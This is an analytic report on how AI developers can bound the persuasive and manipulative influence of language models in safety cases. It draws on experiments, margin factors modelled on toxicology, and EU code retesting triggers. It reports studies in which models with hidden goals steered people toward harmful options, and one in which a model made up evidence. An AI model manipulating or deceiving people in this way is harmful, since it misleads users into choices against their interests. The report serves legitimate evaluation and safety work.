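The Save the Children experiment is a good comparison of AI with professionals but a weaker basis for an upper bound, because Hackenburg and colleagues tested only one strategy for raising money. The combined prompt might have had an effect larger than 21.3 pp, but nobody has tried it.

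Repeating the search is also expensive. As in the hypothetical campaign trial, detecting a difference of 3 pp in a yes-or-no outcome takes about 4,400 people per group. At £12 an hour and seven minutes per conversation, paying participants for the conversations alone costs about £6,000 per prompt. A developer can afford this for a few outcomes but not for every action that a model might influence. It has to choose the outcomes closest to the harms in its safety case and limit its claims to those.

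### Choices that harm the chooser

Donating to charity and signing a petition are fairly harmless. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether a model can talk people into choices that are bad for them. Each of 233 participants imagined having a problem, such as buying a fitness tracker on a budget or falling out with a close friend. They rated four options, one good and three harmful, before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with a version of GPT-4o. A harmful product might look like a scam or hide the cost of a subscription, and a harmful response to the friend might be to blame oneself.

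One version had instructions to help, a manipulative version had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. On the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases with the manipulative version and 12.8 percent with the helpful one. On the financial problems, the gap is either about 33 or about 27 points, because the paper's results section gives 61.4 and 28.3 percent while its abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8. Adding the list of tactics had no measurable effect, as in Google DeepMind's policy experiments.

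These gaps also include the loss of good advice. On the financial problems, the helpful version led people to switch to the best option in 31.7 percent of cases, compared with 5.3 percent for the manipulative version. This is the right comparison if people would otherwise have had a good adviser, but the gap is probably too large if they would have decided alone.

No experiment of this kind can measure the harm directly. Sabour and colleagues used invented products and screened out people with physical or mental health conditions. Akbulut and colleagues explain that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so they looked for small, apparent harms instead. They presented the study to participants as a test of an investment platform or a health service, and offered them chances to commit real bonus money to invented funds and supplements. The table lists where the groups that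 talked to Gemini differed detectably from the group that read one-sided cards.

| Subject | Opinion or preference | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More change with AI | More people signed a petition | No detectable difference in donations |
| Investment | More change with AI | No detectable difference in asking for a financial adviser | More people invested their bonus |
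| Health | Mixed | No detectable difference in asking for a health adviser | No detectable difference in paying for a supplement |

Although the model was the same throughout, its effect on opinions didn't predict which actions people would take. A developer that had tested only policy might have concluded that Gemini changes people's views but doesn't get them to commit money, which the investment results contradict. The null results aren't evidence of safety either, because the cards were also persuasive.

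A charity appeal is also a doubtful stand-in for fraud. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lesson on how AI works makes people harder to persuade. Some of their 274 participants talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, and others talked to one that tried to get money from them for no particular cause. Adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the odds of paying were 85 percent lower without a cause. For example, if half of people gave to the charity, about 13 percent would pay the other chatbot.

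This may not mean that a charity experiment overestimates fraud, because a real scammer would invent a cause and could well claim to be Save the Children. The experiment also had no group without persuasion, so it can't separate the chatbots' influence from how willing people already were to pay. Those who paid gave an average of $43 to $72, which is several hours' wages at the study's pay rate, so they were probably not treating it as their own money.

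### Influence without a goal

In all of these experiments, someone had given the persuasive model a goal, but models without one can influence people too. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study of the summaries that popular chatbots write in response to simple questions about history. The summaries influenced readers' social and political opinions, even though nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade anyone. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the shifts were subtle and could happen even when the facts were accurate and the question neutral.

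*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect from framing. The researchers asked 336 people whether to change US defense spending. People who talked to a chatbot that framed the question in terms of certain values chose significantly different budgets from those who talked to a neutral one, even though the researchers controlled the content and avoided open partisanship and misinformation. These chatbots were designed to frame the subject, so the result is less direct evidence about ordinary models. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a preprint by Yousefi and Madsen, *How AI chatbots shape political attitudes when they are not prompted to persuade*, to support the claim that everyday exchanges with chatbots can shift political views.

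Leaving out the instruction to persuade made much more difference in the book experiment. With Chat–Placement, the models described sponsored and other books similarly, and people chose sponsored books only 4.4 percentage points more often than with the search engine, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A model can describe five novels evenhandedly because each comes with its own blurb, but a short account of a war or a strike has to leave most things out, and what it includes may favor one side.

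In a single conversation about a single issue, a model told to persuade will almost certainly have more influence than one that isn't, so the measured effect should be a safe upper bound. But unprompted influence reaches far more people. If a model's answers lean the same way for everyone, a shift of 1 percentage point among 10 million users produces about as much total change as a shift of 13.9 points among 720,000. Unprompted influence may also affect opinions that no persuasion experiment asked about. A developer can look for such effects by having people ask the model ordinary questions, then comparing their views on a wide range of issues with those of people who got their answers elsewhere.

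### Votes, medical decisions and large payments

All the real actions in these experiments had low stakes. Participants gave up a name and email address, a small bonus, or a book that most of them valued at less than $2. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their petition results may not extend to higher-stakes behavior such as vaccination. The effects on low-stakes actions would be safe upper bounds if people are harder to sway when more is at stake, which is more plausible for some decisions than for others.

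A voter gives up nothing by changing their vote, however much the election matters to the country. In that respect, changing a vote is more like signing a petition than making a large payment, at least for voters with little attachment to either side.

A medical decision can have grave consequences even when the patient sees two treatments as about equally good. A slight nudge could then decide which one the patient chooses, as it could for someone choosing between two similar novels. The patient will probably think harder than someone choosing a novel, but that may not help if the model is the main source of information. The supplement experiments offer little guidance here, because the participants weren't choosing a treatment for a serious illness.

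Higher stakes seem most likely to reduce the effect when payments are large, since people hesitate and a bank or relative may step in. But a scammer can build up to a large payment gradually. In the second petition experiment, leading people from small agreements to an explicit pledge raised signing by 20.6 pp, one of the larger effects. Over several weeks, a scammer could use the same approach to get someone to send £1 and eventually their savings, and an experiment with one conversation and one payment wouldn't detect this.

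The little evidence on larger sums doesn't suggest that people become much harder to persuade. The first petition experiment randomly varied the bonus from 50p to £4. The conversations increased donations by 8p on average, and by 12p among people with a bonus of £2 or £4. That is about 4 percent of the larger bonuses, compared with 4.9 percent overall, so the share fell only slightly, if at all. But bonuses of up to £4 are too small to show what people would do with £1,000.

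A developer could test a wider range of sums by giving people £1, £10 or £100 to keep or donate, and could limit the cost by carrying out only one in a hundred decisions, chosen at random. If the share given fell steadily as the sum rose, the developer would have some reason to treat the £1 share as an upper bound for larger sums. If the share stayed level, the amount a manipulator could take from each person would grow in proportion to what that person had.

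## How large a margin the argument needs

An untested prompt, a second conversation or a different group of users could each make a deployed model's influence larger than the measured effect. To use the measured effect as an upper bound, a developer has to add a margin for these possibilities and explain why that margin is large enough.

Some developers have signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which requires them to include a safety margin when they judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must account for later improvements to the model, tests that didn't bring out its full ability, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess. For these four, they must also define measurable levels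 of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but doesn't specify its size or how to calculate it.

### Listing the factors

The simplest method is to list every way the measured effect may be too low, give each one a factor, and multiply the effect by all the factors. A factor of 1.3 means the true influence could be 30 percent larger than measured. The table shows possible factors for the 13.9 percentage point effect on opinions.

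| Why the measured effect may be too low | Evidence | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The one-sided 95 percent limit is about 15.1 pp | 1.09 |
| Better elicitation | In 2025, the information prompt was 27 percent more persuasive than the basic one | 1.3 |
| Updates to the model | The newer GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 pp, the older one by 8.6 pp | 1.4 |
| Untested issues | A guess that true effects vary between issues with a standard deviation of 2 pp | 1.3 |
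| Other countries | Chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in Canada and Poland, against 3.9 in the US | 2.6 |
| Users who start out opposed | In the 2025 preprint, the best combination of methods moved opponents by 26.5 pp and people overall by 15.9 pp | 1.7 |
| Repeated use | About 40 percent of the effect remained after a month | 1.7 monthly, 5 weekly |
| Trust in a familiar model | No measurement | Unknown |
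| Distress or dependence | No measurement | Unknown |

Even leaving out repeated use, multiplying the known factors turns 13.9 pp into about 158 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The result is too high partly because the factors overlap. The Canadians and Poles probably moved further because their opinions were weaker, but the British participants in 2026 were already discussing policies on which many people have weak opinions. A developer that starts from the British result therefore shouldn't need the full factor of 2.6. It also shouldn't count the gain from the information prompt again, since the 2026 experiments used that prompt, so the factor of 1.3 has to represent the gain from some better method that nobody has tried.

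The factor for untested issues is the least certain of the quantified factors. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points across the ten issues they tested. This suggests that issues differ a lot, although some of the range is sampling error and AI's own effect may vary less than its lead.

A developer who leaves out a row because it has no number is in effect giving it a factor of 1. For people in distress, that is a strong claim, because it assumes the measured effect needs no adjustment.

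It isn't clear that the factors should be multiplied. In the 2025 experiments, adding the gains from the separate methods gives 15.1 pp, while multiplying the corresponding percentage gains gives 16.8 pp. The estimate for the best combination, 15.9 pp, lies between the two and is too imprecise to favor either. Adding and multiplying give similar results for gains this small, but very different results for a table of large factors.

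### The factors of ten in toxicology

Toxicologists have long had a similar problem. They can't ethically give people a chemical to find out how much of it is harmful, so they rely on indirect evidence, often from animals. They conventionally take a dose at which the animals showed no harm, divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. If rats show no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day.

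These factors are round numbers, but toxicologists can compare them with data. WHO's *Guidance Document on Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization* (2017) replaces single factors with ranges estimated from past studies. For differences between species, it uses comparisons that adjust for body size. For differences between people, it uses data on how their bodies process chemicals and how strongly they react. For differences between short and long exposure, it compares shorter animal studies with longer ones.

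*Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* applies the method to PCE, a dry-cleaning solvent. The calculation starts from 4.3 parts per million (ppm), a concentration at which researchers had observed an effect in people, so it needs no factor for species. It then uses three factors:

| Adjustment | Central estimate | How many times larger the 95th percentile is |
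|---|---|---|
| From a dose with an observed effect to one without | 10 | 3 |
| From that dose to one with a defined small effect | 1/3 | 4.7 |
| From a typical person to the most sensitive 1 percent | 9.7 | 4.3 |

Dividing 4.3 by the three central estimates gives a best guess of 0.13 ppm. The last column shows how uncertain each adjustment is. Multiplying the three uncertainties gives about 61, which would lower the limit to 0.002 ppm, but all three adjustments are unlikely to be too small by that much at once. The WHO method combines the uncertainties into a single one of about 11, which gives a limit of 0.01 ppm.

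The calculation also shows that the conventional factor of 10 for human variation is less cautious than it looks. The central estimate of the factor needed for the most sensitive 1 percent of people is already close to 10, and the 95th percentile of that estimate is about 42.

The paper can drop the first two adjustments when it starts instead from a concentration estimated directly for the defined small effect. The combined uncertainty then falls from 11 to 4.9, and the limit rises about sixfold, to 0.08 ppm. A developer could likewise benefit from measuring something it would otherwise have to guess, such as how much of an effect remains after three months.

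Persuasion researchers have no body of past studies like toxicology's. To estimate a factor for the difference between survey participants and ordinary users, they would need measurements of persuasiveness in both groups for dozens of models. They could then use the ratios between the two results to see how much margin is usually enough. So far, nobody has published both measurements for even one model.

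Persuasion experiments lack data on individual sensitivity. WHO treats the size of an effect and the share of people who experience it as separate quantities, so a toxicologist can set a limit that protects all but 1 percent of people. A persuasion experiment provides an average effect, which can't support such a limit without further assumptions.

Even with better data, a developer couldn't use toxicology's factor of 10, because it would turn 13.9 percentage points into 139, which is further than an opinion can move. Toxicologists don't have this problem because they divide a dose, which can always be made smaller. The closest equivalent to lowering a dose would be limiting how much the model writes or how often someone can talk to it. Restricting AI to a debater's message length and speed reduced its effect by 4.2 percentage points in 2026. But a developer that relies on such limits is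 making a control argument, since the model could still persuade people more strongly without them.

### Multiplying factors or combining them

WHO's shortcut works for any set of independent factors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the best guess for each factor is 1 and its 95th percentile is *f*, then

combined factor = exp(√((ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)² + … + (ln *f*ₙ)²))

Suppose a developer starts from 13.9 pp and uses factors of 1.09 for sampling error, 1.3 for elicitation, 1.3 for untested issues and 2 for other populations. Multiplying 13.9 pp by all four factors gives an upper bound of 51 pp, while the formula gives 31 pp. The factor of 2 alone would give 28 pp, so the other three add only about 3 pp under the formula. This developer should test a second population before spending money on another round of prompts.

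Multiplying the factors is too cautious when they are independent and each already describes a bad case. With three equally uncertain factors, the true value would exceed the multiplied bound about once in 450 cases, whereas a 95 percent limit allows once in 20. Multiplying can be too lax if the developer leaves out a factor, or if two conditions reinforce each other. For example, a better prompt might work especially well on people who already trust the model.

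The formula sets the bound too low when the factors tend to be large together. Trust could make a user easier to persuade on every issue, and a model that is good at finding persuasive facts might be unusually persuasive both on new issues and in new countries. If the logarithms of the three larger factors have a correlation of 0.5, the bound rises from 31 to 39 pp. If all the factors rise and fall together perfectly, multiplying them gives exactly the right bound.

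A best guess of 1 is also wrong for elicitation, because it implies an even chance that the best available prompt is less persuasive than the one the developer tested. The best available prompt must be at least as persuasive, since anyone can use the tested one. With a best guess of 1.15 and the same 95th percentile of 1.3, the bound in the example rises from 31 to 34 pp.

A harder problem is that a developer has to invent most of these percentiles. In the PCE calculation, the factor of 4.3 for human variation is based on data on many chemicals. The factor of 2 for other populations is a guess informed by one study of three elections, and squaring its logarithm doesn't make it more reliable. Until there are more data, a developer would do better to multiply the factors it can defend and list the others as conditions of the safety case. If the resulting bound is too high to be useful, the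 developer has reason to collect the missing data or claim less.

### A worked calculation

To keep the calculation short, suppose the developer allows only for sampling error, elicitation and repeated use. This leaves out allowances for untested issues, other populations and trust, as well as reductions for inattention and opposing voices.

| Step | Calculation | Upper bound (pp) | Where the number comes from |
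|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence limit | 13.9 + 1.645 × 0.7 | About 15 | Measured effect, with an assumed standard error |
| Elicitation gap | 15 × 1.3 | 19.5 | Assumption |
| Monthly use | 19.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4) | 32.5 | One-month retention from 2025, assuming that sessions add up |
| Weekly use | 19.5 ÷ (1 − 0.8) | 97.5 | The same, assuming that the effect fades steadily |

So the bound is about 20 percentage points for one conversation, 33 for monthly use and 98 for weekly use. If average agreement starts at 40 out of 100, it can't rise by more than 60 points, so the weekly bound of 98 doesn't rule out any possible increase.

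The bound depends much more on how the effects of repeated conversations add up than on the elicitation factor of 1.3. Lowering that factor to 1.1 still gives a bound of 83 pp for weekly use. If each session closes a fixed share of the distance to full agreement, the bound falls to about 27 pp for monthly use and 42 pp for weekly use, but no experiment has shown that opinions behave this way.

The monthly figure may also be too low, because persuasion effects seem to fade more slowly as time passes. The more cautious limit for twelve monthly sessions is 4.9 times the effect of one session, or about 96 percentage points. For a developer that doesn't want to guess the shape of the fading curve, the bound for a year of monthly use is about as uninformative as the bound for weekly use.

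The 20 pp bound for one conversation is more useful, though only for conversations similar to those in the experiment. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 moved belief by 23.2 pp in a single conversation. The two results aren't directly comparable, partly because that model was allowed to make up evidence. But a developer that presented 20 pp as a bound for every subject would already be wrong. It could defend the figure for UK policy issues if it assumed that nobody would find a method more than 30 percent better than the one it tested.

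### A 2025 bound tested against 2026

The European Commission's code asks companies to consider how accurate past assessments were, so it makes sense to check whether a bound from the 2025 experiments would have covered the 13.9 pp measured in 2026. That depends on which 2025 figure the developer would have used.

| 2025 figure | Effect (pp) | Factor needed to reach 13.9 pp | Bound with a factor of 1.3 (pp) |
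|---|---|---|---|
| Average persuasive conversation | 9.4 | 1.48 | 12.2 |
| Information prompt, averaged across models | 10.60 | 1.31 | 13.8 |
| Newer GPT-4o, averaged across prompts | 11.76 | 1.18 | 15.3 |
| Best combination of methods | 15.9 | None | 20.7 |

None of the first three figures would have been high enough to cover the 2026 result without a margin. With a factor of 1.3, the average for the information prompt would still have fallen just short. The estimate for the best combination would have exceeded the 2026 result by 2 percentage points, and even the low end of its sampling error, about 14.5 pp, would have been enough.

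This comparison favors thorough elicitation over adding a standard margin to an average. It also makes the 2025 estimate look slightly better than it should, because 13.9 pp is an average across several models. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 as consistently the best of them, so its effect was presumably higher, closer to 15.9 pp.

Some of the increase between the two studies may come from differences in how they were run rather than from better models. In 2026, elite debaters chose the ten issues on which they expected to argue most persuasively, whereas the 2025 study used 707 issues, most of which weren't chosen for being easy to argue. Every model in the 2026 opinion experiments had the information prompt, while the 2025 averages for each model include weaker prompts. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes in 2026 and an average of 9 minutes in 2025.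 Many of the 2026 participants came back for several sessions, and they didn't know whether they were talking to an AI.

The choice of issues probably raised the 2026 result, so the models may have improved by less than the table suggests. Both studies tested a version of GPT-4o, and its results could help separate the effect of the issues from improvement in the models. If it was more persuasive in 2026 with the same prompt, the issues or participants must account for some of the increase, unless OpenAI had changed the model between the studies.

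It is also only one comparison, between studies that shared several researchers and a recruitment website. It can show that a margin is obviously too small, but not that a margin would hold in another country or for another outcome. A 2025 bound that failed to cover the models of 2026 could still have been correct for the models of 2025, in which case the mistake would have been to keep using it after a new model came out.

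### How long a margin stays valid

An upper bound can go out of date quickly. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 pp more persuasive than the version less than eight months older. In the worked calculation, the factor of 1.3 provides 4.5 pp of margin, so a similar gain would leave 1 pp for better prompts.

For persuasion, a change in the later stages of training is a better reason to retest than an increase in scale. At the 2025 study's rate of 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute, a model trained with four times as much compute would be only about 1 pp more persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o were, as far as Hackenburg and colleagues could tell, the same size, so scale probably doesn't explain the difference in their persuasiveness. A developer that ran new persuasion experiments only when training compute had grown by a certain amount would therefore miss most of the risk.

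The European Commission's code has a broader set of triggers. Companies have to update their report on a model when they have reason to think that their argument for its safety no longer holds. Its examples translate easily to persuasion:

- The model gets further training, new tools or more computing power for each reply.
- The company changes how people use it, for instance by adding long-term memory or building it into a companion app.
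- Someone uses it or a similar model in a serious case of manipulation, or nearly succeeds in doing so.
- New research undermines the original test, for instance by finding a much more persuasive prompt or an effect that lasts longer than expected.

If the company itself changes the model, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It also has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, including one for models whose abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report. This exception makes less sense for persuasion, because an unchanged model can become more influential as users learn to trust it or share better prompts. The company would still have to act on new research, but only if it noticed that research.

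The code also requires companies to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their argument would fail. A developer could state, for example, that its bound no longer holds if anyone measures a single-conversation effect above 19.5 percentage points on a UK policy issue, or if more than 40 percent of the effect remains after a month. With conditions this specific, an outside researcher could show that the safety case was no longer valid.

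Current practice for other capabilities offers little help in choosing the size of the margin. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention not to underestimate what a model can do, which is a goal rather than a margin. Google DeepMind sets its safety buffer partly by expert judgment, and Dassanayake and colleagues don't suggest a size for the buffer they propose.

In some technical tests, developers build a kind of margin into the scoring. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes the use of "pass@5" in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task 30 percent of the time would have an 83 percent chance of passing. Persuasion tests have no simple counterpart, because the first attempt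 may change the person's mind or make them suspicious of the second.

A developer can test a minor update without repeating every experiment by randomly assigning participants to the old or new version and measuring the difference directly. If ratings have a standard deviation of 16 points, about 2,000 conversations per version would give a 95 percent interval of ±1 pp. At the pay and conversation length of the 2026 experiments, paying participants would cost about £11,000.

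If the new version proved 2 pp more persuasive, the starting limit would rise from 15 to 17 pp, plus an allowance for uncertainty in the comparison. The developer could keep its bound of 19.5 pp only by assuming an elicitation gap of at most 1.15. If it still estimated the gap at 1.3, it would have to raise the bound to 22 pp and check that this was still below the dangerous level.
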